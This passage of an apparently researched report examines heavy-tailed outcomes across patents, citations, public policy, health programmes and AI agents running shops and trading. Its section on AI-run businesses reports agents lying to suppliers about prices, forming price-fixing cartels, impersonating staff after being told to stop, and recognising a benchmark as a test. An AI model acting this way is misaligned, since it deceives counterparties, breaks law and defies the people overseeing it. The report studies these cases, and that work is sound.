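The sample adds to the uncertainty because it leaves out everyone who quit physics early. The source of Q matters a great deal to a funder that wants discoveries rather than citations, because an agent could raise its Q by promoting its papers more effectively without improving the research.

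### What patents are worth

Patents allow a rough check in money. *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation* (Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies, 2000) compiles several datasets on the rewards from inventions. The figures for the German patents, which date from 1977, come from surveys and interviews with owners who had paid to keep their patents for the full term. The university figures are royalties, and the drug figures are estimated profits. The exponents come from a straight line fitted to roughly the most valuable quarter of each dataset.

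| Data | Observations | Share of value in the top 10% | α in the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| German patents, German inventions | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| German patents, US inventions | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Harvard patent licences | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Licences from six US universities | 350–466 | 91.5–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| New drugs, 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 |
| New drugs, 1980–84 | 66 | 48% | 1.36 |

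These tails are much heavier than those of citations. The data don't justify concluding that the mean is infinite, even though a power law with α below 1 has an infinite mean. For the German inventions, α is 0.42 over all the observations and 0.87 in the upper part, so the tail gets lighter farther out, as a lognormal's does. Scherer and colleagues find that a lognormal usually fits best.

Harhoff, Vopel and Scherer also preferred the lognormal to a power law for patents of this kind in *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions* (1997). Using different data, Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen reached the opposite conclusion in 2004. According to Sanditov's *Patent Citations, the Value of Innovations and Technological Trajectories* (2005), they showed that the power law fits better if the researcher sets the start of the tail correctly.

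Scherer and colleagues concluded that research opportunities probably differ enormously in size, because the success of some projects and failure of others would not alone produce the observed skew. In data that Edwin Mansfield collected from 16 companies, a research project had a 57% chance of technical success, a technical success had a 65% chance of reaching the market, and a marketed product had a 74% chance of earning an adequate return. When Scherer and colleagues simulated projects that passed through three such stages and had equal profit potential, the top 10% earned only 24% of the profits, about half the share in the least skewed row of the table.

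Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, conclude that many failures are not a sign of a bad public technology programme. They recommend funding many projects, but warn that even a large portfolio will have unpredictable returns.

Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017), in *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, valued far more patents, 1.8 million that US companies received between 1926 and 2010. Their method has four steps:

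- Take the company's share-price movement over the three days starting when the patent office grants the patent, and subtract the movement of the whole market.
- Estimate how much of the remainder is due to the patent. On average, patents explain only about 1.5% of the variance.
- Multiply by the company's market value, and divide by the number of patents it received that day.
- Multiply by 2.27, because investors had already expected a grant with a probability of about 56%.

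In 1982 dollars, the median patent was worth $3.2 million, the mean was $10.4 million, and 1% of patents were worth more than $121 million. The upper half of the distribution resembles a lognormal with a σ of about 1.5, in which the top 10% account for roughly 60% of the value.

Most of this spread reflects differences between companies. The 99th percentile of the dollar values is about 10,000 times the 1st percentile. For the estimated effect on a company's value, the same ratio is about ten (1.07% to 0.11%). The rest of the spread must come from the sizes of the companies and from how many patents they received on one day.

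Kogan and colleagues assume that the values of a company's patents follow a normal distribution cut off at zero, which is light-tailed. They got similar estimates when they assumed heavy tails instead, which suggests that three days of noisy share prices contain little information about the shape of the distribution. We therefore cannot tell from their estimates whether a research manager inside one company faces a heavy-tailed choice.

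None of these figures, for papers or patents, measures what would have happened without the work. If a rival group was about to publish the same result, a paper with 1,000 citations may have advanced science by only a few months.

### How well citations track value

A patent's citations are only loosely related to its economic value. Kogan and colleagues find that one more citation goes with an increase of 0.1% to 3.2% in a patent's estimated value. They cite an IBM patent on a system for reserving an aeroplane toilet, which received 21 citations and ranked in the top 20% of its year, but IBM let it lapse. IESE Business School describes the reverse case, a Coca-Cola patent on a drinks dispenser that received four citations in a decade but ranked in the top 1% of its technological class for economic value.

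A patent's monetary value can also differ from the good it does. A patent can be valuable to its owner mainly because it keeps competitors out, and customers then pay for some of the owner's gain. An agent that maximised patent value would seek such patents as much as useful inventions.

Radicchi and colleagues warn that citations to a paper often do not reflect its scientific merit, and are often not meant to. Authors cite themselves, and papers with more authors tend to get more citations. The choice of field can affect citation counts more than anything an author does within it. Papers with 100 citations are about 50 times as common in developmental biology as in aerospace engineering, so an agent rewarded for raw counts would have an incentive to switch fields. Dividing a paper's citations by its field's average removes that incentive but creates one to choose a narrow field with few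 citations, where a high relative score is easier to reach.

Coordinated citing would be an easier way to raise a paper's citation count. If someone posts two papers a month and cites the same earlier paper in each, the earlier paper gains 24 citations a year in an index that counts preprints. Four fifths of the papers in Redner's study collected fewer than that in 16 years. If a hundred people did this for the same paper, it would gain 2,400 citations in a year, a total reached by fewer than one in 10,000 of the papers in Redner's study. Authors who know nothing of the arrangement would then add more citations through the copying mechanism.

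### AI-assisted papers and the arXiv limit

arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers posted before peer review), now lets authors submit at most two papers a month. AI tools have made papers much faster to write. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions in its artificial-intelligence category grew more than sixfold from 2024 to 2026, according to 闻乐 (2026) of the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Many of the new papers have little substance, and some are "salami" papers, which each report only part of what could have been a single study.

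The limit took effect on 1 October 2026, and Boboris calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. A rejected paper still counts toward the limit of two. But the rule applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out. In October arXiv received 42,152 submissions, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

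The flood of papers affects citation counts as well as moderators. Each new paper cites others, so total citations grow even if useful research doesn't. Splitting one study into four papers, each citing all the earlier ones, can add six citations without any outside reader. If AI tools also copy a larger share of their references from existing lists, r in the copying model rises and the tail gets heavier. An increase in r from 0.5 to 0.6 would lower α from 2 to 1.67.

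Dividing a paper's citation count by the average for its field and year corrects for growth that raises every paper's count in the same proportion, but not for citations that a group directs at its own papers. Thin papers that nobody cites can also distort the corrected score by pulling down the average. If such papers doubled the number published in a field in one year and cited only work from earlier years, that year's average would halve, and the score of every other paper from that year would double.

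## Effects of public policies and aid programmes

Governments and aid donors also choose among uncertain projects, but much of what they buy, such as better health or schooling, has no market price. Economists therefore compare programmes by estimating how much good each one does per dollar. Each draw here is a policy or programme, and its outcome is that ratio. Many of the estimates come from randomized trials, or from natural experiments in which an arbitrary rule determined who took part, so they come much closer to measuring the effects of actions than citation counts or company sizes do.

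### US policies and the marginal value of public funds

Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2020), in *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies*, compared 133 changes in US policy over half a century, from preschools to tax cuts. For each one they calculated the marginal value of public funds (MVPF):

MVPF = what recipients would pay for the policy / its net cost to the government

The net cost is the initial spending plus any later effects on the budget. A cash payment that changes nobody's behaviour has an MVPF of 1. The MVPF falls if the payment leads recipients to work less and pay less tax, and rises if it leads them to earn more and pay more tax.

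One example is the expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to more pregnant women and infants between 1979 and 1992. The insurance cost $3,473 per woman. Some mothers worked less, which cost the government $564, and more of the children later went to college, which cost it $371. But the children needed about $1,400 less in public spending on hospital care and paid about $10,000 more in tax as adults (partly a forecast). The government's net gain was $7,014 per woman.

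Hendren and Sprung-Keyser assign an infinite marginal value of public funds (MVPF) to any policy that benefits its recipients and pays for itself. About one in six policies in their main sample qualifies, including three of the four major expansions of children's health insurance. Direct spending on the health and education of low-income children had an average MVPF above 5, while most policies for adults had an MVPF between 0.5 and 2.

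A policy with an infinite MVPF can produce less benefit than one with a finite MVPF. For each dollar spent, a later expansion of Medicaid to older children gave recipients $0.86 of value and left the government $0.20 better off, so its MVPF is infinite. The Abecedarian preschool programme gave $2.62 of value per dollar spent at a net cost of $0.22, so its MVPF is about 12. If a dollar counts equally whether families or the government receive it, the preschool programme produced a surplus of $2.40 per dollar spent, compared with $1.06 for the Medicaid expansion. An agent told to maximise the MVPF would still choose the Medicaid expansion.

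The ratio also creates a heavy tail of its own. Suppose every policy is worth W to its recipients, and the net cost G varies smoothly across policies, with some values just above zero and some just below. For large x, the MVPF exceeds x without being infinite only if G is between 0 and W/x. The chance of that is about

f(0) · W/x,

where f(0) is the probability density of the net cost at zero. This is a power law with a tail exponent α of 1, even though the benefits are identical and the costs may be light-tailed. Discarding the infinite values would not remove it. The highest finite MVPF in the main sample, about 350, belongs to a change in community-college tuition in Texas, with a value of $10.69 and a net cost of $0.03 per dollar spent. If the net cost were $0.10, the MVPF would be 107, and the 95% confidence interval for that cost runs from −$2.08 to $2.10.

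A conventional benefit-cost ratio avoids the problem by counting any savings to the government as benefits and dividing by the up-front cost. Dividing only the value to recipients by the up-front cost also works. By that measure, the median policy in the main sample delivers about $1.20 per dollar and the highest, a grant for low-income students in Texas, delivers $86. The confidence interval for the highest figure runs from $0.77 to $174, so the $86 estimate is weak evidence that the true effects are so skewed.

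MVPFs vary little within some categories, ranging from 0.43 to 1.03 for unemployment insurance, 0.74 to 0.96 for disability insurance, and 0.65 to 0.91 for housing vouchers. These programmes mostly move money from taxpayers to recipients, and a dollar of benefits is seldom worth much more than a dollar. Investments in children can have much larger effects because the gains continue throughout their working lives. Studies of children's outcomes were about 3.7 times as likely to be published if they found a significant benefit, but correcting for this publication bias hardly changed the pattern.

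The Social Science Research Council's *Measuring the Social Returns to Government Innovation* counts 143 policies with estimates of the marginal value of public funds (MVPF) on the website of Policy Impacts, a research team at MIT. *A Welfare Analysis of Policies Impacting Climate Change* (Hahn, Hendren and colleagues, 2024) adds 96 US climate policies. Subsidies for efficient appliances, home insulation and hybrid cars have MVPFs around 1, while tax credits for wind power reach 5.87. About 2 of that 5.87 comes from the assumption that building turbines today makes future ones cheaper.

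The ratio is much larger when the options include other countries. Hahn and colleagues estimate that subsidies for efficient cookstoves in Kenya have an MVPF of 37 counting only the benefits to Americans of lower carbon emissions, and 323 counting benefits worldwide. They warn that the estimates for such international subsidies are very uncertain.

The MVPF measures willingness to pay in dollars and gives a dollar the same weight for a poor family as for a rich one. The 1986 cut in the top US income-tax rate has an MVPF of 44, while the introduction of food stamps has an MVPF of 1.04, so an agent that maximised only this ratio would choose the tax cut over food stamps. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser leave readers to decide how much more a dollar matters to one group than to another.

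### Health programmes in poor countries

Health economists often measure benefits in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) prevented, which avoids putting a price on them. Each year of life lost to early death counts as one DALY, and each year lived with a disability counts as a fraction of one, depending on its severity. For example, a year of deafness counts as about one third of a DALY, so ten years of deafness followed by death five years early amounts to about 8.3 DALYs. A programme's cost-effectiveness is the number of DALYs it prevents per $1,000.

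The best-known comparison comes from the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2), a 2006 compendium of cost-effectiveness estimates. *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (Ord, 2013) used it to argue that donors who ignore cost-effectiveness can lose almost all the good they could do. DCP2's estimates for 108 interventions range from 0.02 to 300 DALYs per $1,000, with a median of 5. If a donor spent the same amount on each, the best fifth would produce 80% of the benefit. Even within programmes against HIV and AIDS, educating high-risk groups appears 1,400 times as cost-effective as surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer associated with AIDS.

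A lognormal distribution describes these figures well. The mean is 23 DALYs per $1,000, or 4.6 times the median. In a lognormal, the ratio of mean to median is exp(σ²/2), which gives a σ of about 1.75. With that σ, the top fifth of interventions would account for 82% of the total, close to the actual 80%.

A donor who picks a DCP2 intervention at random can expect the mean number of DALYs prevented per dollar, so the mean is a fairer baseline than the median or the worst for measuring what a donor can gain by choosing carefully. The top 2.5% of the interventions prevent 11 times as many DALYs per dollar as the mean. The ratio of best to worst, about 15,000, is a poor guide to this gain because one nearly useless intervention can make it arbitrarily large.

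### Cost-effectiveness in other fields

80,000 Hours' *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023) makes the same comparison for other health data, social policy, education and climate change.

| Data | Top 2.5% relative to the median | Top 2.5% relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Health in poor countries, DCP2 | 52 | 11 |
| Health in poor countries, third edition | 38 | 10 |
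| Public health in the UK | 120 | 15 |
| US social policies with positive benefits | 68 | 16 |
| Education in low- and middle-income countries | 220 | 20 |
| Cutting greenhouse gases | 18 | 8 |
| Education in the UK | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Every row except the last suggests a heavy tail, but some of the figures are based on very few cases. The study of education in low- and middle-income countries covers 41 interventions, so its top 2.5% is a single intervention. The climate comparison covers only about 20.

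Part of the spread comes from mixing fields. The top 2.5% of US social policies have an average benefit-cost ratio of 360, but this falls to 160 for school programmes alone and about 20 for criminal justice alone. The row for social policies leaves out the 19% that did more harm than good. Their losses are heavy-tailed too, so an agent that tries many new social programmes should expect occasional very bad results as well as very good ones.

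Cost-effectiveness can be heavy-tailed even when effects are not, because costs also vary. AidGrade, which collects trials of development programmes, found that their effect sizes were roughly normally distributed. Suppose one school programme raises test scores by 0.1 standard deviations for $2 per pupil, and another raises them by 0.2 for $400. The second has twice the effect, but the first achieves 100 times as much per dollar.

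A tail that comes from low costs is of limited use to a large donor. If only 10 million pupils can benefit from the $2 programme, it can use only $20 million. Other donors may also have already funded the best options. Childhood vaccination is one of the most cost-effective interventions in the health data, but the Gates Foundation and international agencies already fund most of it.

### How much of the spread is error

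Cost-effectiveness estimates multiply several uncertain numbers, such as how common a disease is, how well a treatment works, and what it costs to deliver. If each number can be wrong by a certain percentage, the errors multiply too, which worsens the optimizer's curse.

A simple model shows how much errors in the estimates exaggerate the differences between programmes. Suppose the logarithm of each estimate is the logarithm of the true value plus an independent normal error. Let R be the share of the variance in the log estimates that comes from real differences between programmes. If a programme appears k times as good as the median, the best guess is that it is really k^R times as good.

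If a programme appears 100 times as good as the median, and half the variance is error (so R is 0.5), the programme is probably about ten times as good as the median. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, and half of that is 2.3, the logarithm of 10. The table repeats the calculation for other values of R. Its last column shows how the 2.5% of programmes with the highest estimates would really compare with the average programme if the log estimates have a standard deviation of 1.75, as in DCP2.

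| Real share of variance, R | Best guess for a programme that appears 100 times the median | True value of the top 2.5%, relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 times | 17 times |
| 81% | 42 times | 12 times |
| 50% | 10 times | 5.6 times |
| 25% | 3.2 times | 2.6 times |

The discount grows with the size of the estimate. When R is 0.5, an estimate of ten times the median shrinks by a factor of about three, and an estimate of 1,000 times the median shrinks by a factor of about 32. Bing's largest estimates needed almost no discount because their noise was normally distributed. The errors in cost-effectiveness estimates may be as heavy-tailed as the true values, so even an extreme estimate may need a large discount.

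Nobody knows R for the health data. The rows for 81% and 25% correspond to correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 between the log estimates and the log true values. 80,000 Hours thinks the DCP2 estimates are much noisier than a correlation of 0.9 would imply. Overall, it judges that the top 2.5% of measurable interventions in a field are about 3 to 10 times as good as the mean, rather than the 8 to 20 times found in the data.

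Later research on individual programmes also suggests large errors. DCP2 put insecticide-treated bednets at 90 DALYs per $1,000. By 2022 the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that nets could save a life for just under $5,000 in some countries, or about 6 DALYs per $1,000, a fifteenth of the earlier figure. The figure fell partly because donors had already funded the best opportunities. GiveWell still ranks nets among the most cost-effective programmes it knows. More careful estimates would probably lower the figures for many other interventions too, so 6 is not directly comparable with the original median of 5.

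DCP2 estimated that deworming prevents 333 DALYs per $1,000, one of its highest figures, but researchers later found serious errors in the calculation. GiveWell now thinks deworming probably does little, with a small chance that it greatly raises children's incomes as adults. Because deworming is so cheap, that chance makes it about as cost-effective as nets. Most of its estimated value therefore comes from higher incomes, which DALYs do not measure, so an agent told to prevent as many DALYs as possible would have little reason to fund it.

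### Small effects in education and government nudges

In many fields the typical programme achieves very little. 80,000 Hours' *Is it fair to say that most social programmes don’t work?* quotes a 2008 estimate that perhaps 75% or more of rigorously evaluated social programmes have small or no effects. The sociologist Rossi went further in *The Iron Law Of Evaluation And Other Metallic Rules* and proposed that the expected net impact of any large social programme is zero. Programme effects could still be heavy-tailed if a few programmes do far better than the rest, as with Bing's product changes, most of which also did almost nothing.

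Large education trials have found few signs of such programmes. Hugues Lortie-Forgues and Matthew Inglis (2019) reviewed 141 trials commissioned by a British and an American funder, with more than 1.2 million pupils. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The 95% confidence intervals had an average width of 0.30, which implies a standard error of about 0.08. Even if all 141 programmes had the same effect, chance would therefore produce a largest estimate of about 0.26, more than four times the true effect.

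These trials could still have missed a rare breakthrough, such as one in every 500 programmes. But test scores limit how large an effect can be. A gain of three standard deviations would put the average pupil above 99.8% of the others, and no programme could achieve 100 times the average effect of 0.06 standard deviations.

Nudges are small changes in how an organisation presents a choice, such as a reminder letter or a simpler form. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared 26 nudge trials from academic journals with 126 trials by two large US "nudge units", teams that test such changes for government agencies. The nudge-unit trials covered 23 million people and included every trial the units had run, whether or not it succeeded. Nudges raised take-up of the desired behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the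 nudge-unit trials.

DellaVigna and Linos concluded that selective publication, made worse by the small size of many academic trials, explains about 70% of the difference. Suppose a nudge raises take-up by 1.4 percentage points, from 25% to 26.4%, and many researchers test it on 500 people per group. An estimate must reach about 5.4 points to be statistically significant, so only 7% of the trials would find a significant increase. If only those trials were published, the average published estimate would be 6.6 points, almost five times the true effect.

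Some of the academic trials used in-person contact, while government teams relied more often on letters and emails. DellaVigna and Linos found that such differences account for most of the rest of the gap. An agent that chose nudges from the published record would therefore overestimate both the typical gain and the value of searching for an exceptional one. Because nudges cost so little, an increase of 1.4 points can still be well worth having.

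### Results in new places

Even an accurate estimate describes a programme in one place at one time. In *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?* (2020), Eva Vivalt used hundreds of evaluations of development programmes to study how well results carry over. According to the passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, predictions based on the average of earlier similar studies are off by a median of 99% of the predicted value. If earlier trials found an average gain of 0.5 standard deviations, the next result has about an even chance of falling between 0 and 1.

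Some of that error is noise in the new study, but some reflects real differences between places. The malaria death rate in Burkina Faso is about five times Kenya's and 50 times India's, so the same bednet prevents far more deaths there. An agent can use this difference by looking up malaria rates before choosing where to send nets. It is much harder to predict whether a local government will run a programme well. Vivalt found that programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after allowing for study size.

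A programme's average effect across many countries can hide wide local variation. Some agents should therefore treat each programme in a particular place as a separate draw, and the effects of these draws may have a heavier tail than the effects of programme types. An agent would need local evidence to exploit that tail, because a trial elsewhere leaves much uncertain about a programme's local effect.

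### Growth, disasters and national policy

The largest effects of policy may not appear in trial data. Ord calculates that the campaign to eradicate smallpox cost about $400 million and has saved over 100 million lives, at less than $4 each. That is far more cost-effective than anything in DCP2. But eradication could have failed, so its expected value when governments decided to fund it was lower than its value in hindsight.

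Economic growth can produce even larger gains. In *Growth Accelerations* (2005), Ricardo Hausmann, Lant Pritchett and Dani Rodrik identified more than 80 episodes since the 1950s in which a country's annual growth rose by at least two percentage points and stayed higher for at least eight years. Two extra points for eight years leave incomes 17% higher than they would have been. In *Trillions Gained and Lost* (2016), Pritchett, Kunal Sen and colleagues estimated that the 20 largest accelerations produced combined gains of about $30 trillion, and that the 20 largest slowdowns caused losses of about $35 trillion.

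These totals depend heavily on population, which a government's adviser cannot choose. The same rise in income per person is worth several hundred times as much in China as in Botswana. The list of accelerations also contains only successes. To estimate the distribution of policy effects, researchers would need to know how many countries tried similar reforms without success, and how fast each country would have grown without the reforms.

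Hausmann and colleagues found that standard explanations predicted growth accelerations poorly. Most economic reforms did not lead to an acceleration, and most accelerations did not follow a major reform. Countries also change many policies at once, and growth tends to improve after an unusually bad decade anyway. The data suggest that changes in growth can be enormous, but they provide little evidence of how much of the change any particular policy caused.

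This leaves an agent with almost no evidence to guide its choices. Suppose it can spend $10 million on advice that might start an acceleration worth $100 billion. If the advice raises the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, the expected benefit is ten times the cost, but if it raises the chance by only 0.001 points, the expected benefit is a tenth of the cost. No feasible number of national cases would be enough to distinguish between these two possibilities.

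Government budgets offer much more data, but they show how governments make decisions, not what the decisions achieve. In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009), Bryan Jones, Frank Baumgartner and colleagues found that yearly changes in spending followed power laws in several Western democracies. Most budget lines barely change from year to year, while a few rise or fall dramatically. These changes can differ greatly in size from their effects, since a government can double its spending on a programme to no effect, or save thousands of lives by changing one rule at almost no cost.

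Policy disasters provide clearer evidence of extreme effects, though only from a handful of cases. The famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise the country rapidly, killed between 16.5 and 45 million people from 1959 to 1961. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine*, concluded that the country had enough food to prevent mass starvation even after a poor harvest. The state had set its grain quotas in advance and did not adjust them to what each region grew, so it took too much from places where the harvest had fallen most. Local officials had also exaggerated their harvests to meet political targets, which led the state to take more grain from people already short of food.

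## Profit earned by AI agents in shops and markets

Several companies have given AI agents small businesses or trading accounts to run and scored them by profit. Profit is easier to measure than the effects of a policy, and an agent that makes every decision is responsible for much of the result. Each draw is one business or account that an agent runs for a fixed period, and the outcome is its profit or loss.

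### A simulated vending machine

The best-known test is *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that puts AI agents in charge of businesses to see what goes wrong. An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers on the internet, bargains with them by email, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. Some suppliers go out of business or try to cheat the agent, and customers can demand refunds. A run ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

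The table combines the top of the leaderboard with three models that Andon Labs ran six times each in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average final balance | Published spread |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – |
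| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | – |

These results are fairly close together. If the ± figure is a standard deviation, GPT-6 Astra's runs vary by about 7% around their average. If it is the standard error of a five-run average, individual runs vary √5 times as much, or about 15%. The top model's result on the leaderboard is only 2.1 times the tenth's.

Five runs could easily miss a rare disaster, since an event with a 1% chance per run has a 95% chance of never appearing in five. Disasters were common in the first version of the test. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reports that every model had some runs that went badly wrong, for example because the agent misread a delivery schedule, and that agents seldom recovered from the worst of these breakdowns.

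A stronger model does not always earn more. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, came 12th in a test of running a vending machine for a year. It recognised the test and recalled details of the paper about it. It treated failing suppliers and complaining customers as possible traps, and ordered too little to qualify for wholesale prices.

### Why demand limits the gains

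According to Fable 5.2's recollection, the simulation gives each product a reference price, a base level of sales and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales fall as the price rises. Suppose a machine sells ten cans a day at $2, and the elasticity is 2. If each can costs the agent c and sells for p, the daily profit is

(p − c) · 10 · (2/p)².

When the cost c is $1, the best price is $2 and the profit is $10 a day. If the agent bargains the cost down to $0.80, the best price falls to $1.60 and the profit rises to $12.50. Better decisions therefore bring moderate gains, and there is a limit to how far a wholesaler will lower its price.

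The research group Epoch AI cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. That is only about four times GPT-6 Astra's score, though it is not a strict maximum. Potential losses are also small, because an agent that starts with $500 and cannot borrow can lose at most $500.

Luck in individual sales also averages out. Suppose the agent makes 7,300 sales a year, each with an average profit of $2 and a standard deviation of $1. If the sales are independent, the yearly total is close to normally distributed, with a mean of $14,600 and a standard deviation of only $85. Most of the variation between runs must therefore come from decisions or events that affect many sales at once, such as the choice of supplier. These can make profits more variable, but the number of available customers still limits sales.

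### Real shops

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, a test in which AI models ran a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first month, a Claude model turned down $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online, and sold metal cubes at a loss. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800. In a second phase, newer models with better tools largely stopped losing money.

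*Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, who doubted that humans could now run the machine much better, though he was judging his own company's work. *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that another machine went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock. Demand within an office also limits how much even a perfectly run machine can sell.

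Larger shops have struggled. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026) describes a café in Stockholm where human baristas work for an agent called Mona. About a month after opening in mid-April, the café had sold more than $5,700 of food and drink, but less than $5,000 remained of its budget of over $21,000. Much of the spending was on one-time setup costs. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026) reports that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the AI model cost at least as much as the café took in.

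Petersson's talk *Vending-Bench* (2026) describes two mistakes at the café. When the agent ran on Google's Gemini, it gave a customer a 99% discount. After Andon Labs replaced Gemini with a GPT model, the agent concluded that the opening hours were ideal because the café had no sales outside them, although it had never opened at any other time. An agent that reads its records this way will not discover a better option, however heavy-tailed the possible outcomes are.

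The café results do not show which model is the better manager, because Gemini ran the café during the burst of publicity after it opened and GPT took over later. Petersson also points out that a single shop cannot show how often a given failure would occur. Andon Labs therefore now copies a real shop's history into a simulation and replays the same situation many times.

### What the bank balance leaves out

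The score in Vending-Bench 2 excludes the cost of running the model. A simulated year costs $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these costs reduces Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381.

Scoring agents by profit also rewards successful dishonesty. Andon Labs describes a run in which Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the false price. On 5,000 sodas, the lie would save the agent $1,750, and the supplier's loss would not affect the score. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for, and Grok 4.7 refused most refunds.

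Some agents also fixed prices. In a version of the test where several agents run machines at the same location, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

In the United States, a company convicted of price-fixing can be fined $100 million, over a thousand times what a good strategy earns in the simulated year. A shop's profit can therefore be light-tailed even when the harm it might cause is heavy-tailed. The agents at Project Vend came close to a less serious offence. They planned to agree a fixed price for a future delivery of onions, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. In Stockholm, Mona impersonated Andon Labs employees in emails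 to the alcohol licensing department. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona did this again, under another colleague's name, after being told to stop.

It is uncertain how far the simulated misconduct predicts behaviour in real shops. Petersson describes a case in which Fable considered refusing a refund because the customer was simulated and could not be harmed. The simulation may also reward bluffing too much. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) criticises Vending-Bench because its suppliers are language models, which can give an agent better terms in return for unrealistic promises.

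### How heavy the tails of asset returns are

Shelf space and local demand don't limit a trading agent, and the price changes it bets on are heavy-tailed. Vasiliki Plerou, Parameswaran Gopikrishnan and co-authors (1999) studied five-minute price changes for 1,000 large US companies and daily changes for about 16,000 companies over 35 years. Over periods from five minutes to about 16 days, the tails were close to a power law with a tail exponent α of about 3. Over longer periods, returns slowly approached a normal distribution. In Rama Cont's 2001 review of research on asset returns, most estimates of α fall between 2 and 5.

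With α = 3, the variance is finite, and a price move twice as large is eight times as rare. If a market falls by more than 5% in a day about once every three years, it should fall by more than 20% about once in 190 years. Under a normal distribution with a daily standard deviation of 1%, a 20% fall would effectively never happen, but the US stock market fell by about that much on 19 October 1987.

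These figures describe the returns from holding an asset. An agent's profits depend on which assets it trades, how much it borrows, and whether it buys or sells insurance against large price moves, so they can be far more skewed than the market's returns.

### A steady profit with a rare large loss

Suppose an agent sells insurance on $1 million of shares. Each month it collects $400, and if the shares fall by more than 20% during the month, it pays for the loss beyond 20%. Assume that such a fall has a 0.5% chance each month, and that larger falls follow a power law with α = 3, up to a total loss.

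The average payout after such a fall is the integral of (0.2/x)³ from x = 0.2 to x = 1, which is 9.6% of the insured value, or $96,000. The expected cost is 0.5% of that, or $480 a month. The agent collects $400 a month, so it loses an average of $80 a month.

The agent's accounts will probably look excellent. It has an 89% chance (0.995^24) of going two years without making a payout, in which case it reports a profit of $9,600 and no losing months. The chance of going five years without one is 74%. When a payout does come, there is a 1 in 8 chance that the shares have fallen by more than 40%, which costs the agent over $200,000.

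If a company tested many agents for two years and kept the one with the steadiest profits, it might well choose one that sells this kind of insurance. Capping the agent's monthly reward would not help if the cap also limited the penalty for the payout.

The same pattern can arise without any insurance contract. An agent that bets on near-certain events, or that doubles its stake after each loss, collects many small gains and occasionally suffers a very large loss. Training on short records of profit is enough to favour such strategies, even if neither the agent nor its owner intends this.

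### Language models trading real money

Trials so far have been too short to reveal such losses reliably. In the first season of Alpha Arena, in October and November 2025, the start-up Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures for about 17 days. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22% and DeepSeek's model about 5%. The other four lost between 31% and 63%, and GPT-5 lost the most.

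Luck could easily have produced the winner. The six returns averaged −28%, with a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points. If the models were equally good and their returns were drawn from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, the best of six would gain about 16% on average, not far below Qwen's 22%. The models also traded the same few coins over the same days, so one wrong guess about the direction of the market could have hurt several of them.

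In a second season later that year, eight models traded US stocks for about two weeks in four competitions, with $10,000 per model in each. Only an experimental version of Grok made money overall, gaining about 12%. *Prediction Arena* (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade from 12 January to 9 March 2026 on Kalshi, a prediction market where traders bet on real events. Each model lost between 16.0% and 30.8%.

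Such trials can establish little about a trader's skill. If a very good trader's average yearly return above that of safe assets equals the standard deviation of that excess return, then after T years the measured average is expected to be √T standard errors above zero.

| Length of trial | Expected evidence of skill, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 17 days | 0.2 |
| 57 days | 0.4 |
| 1 year | 1.0 |
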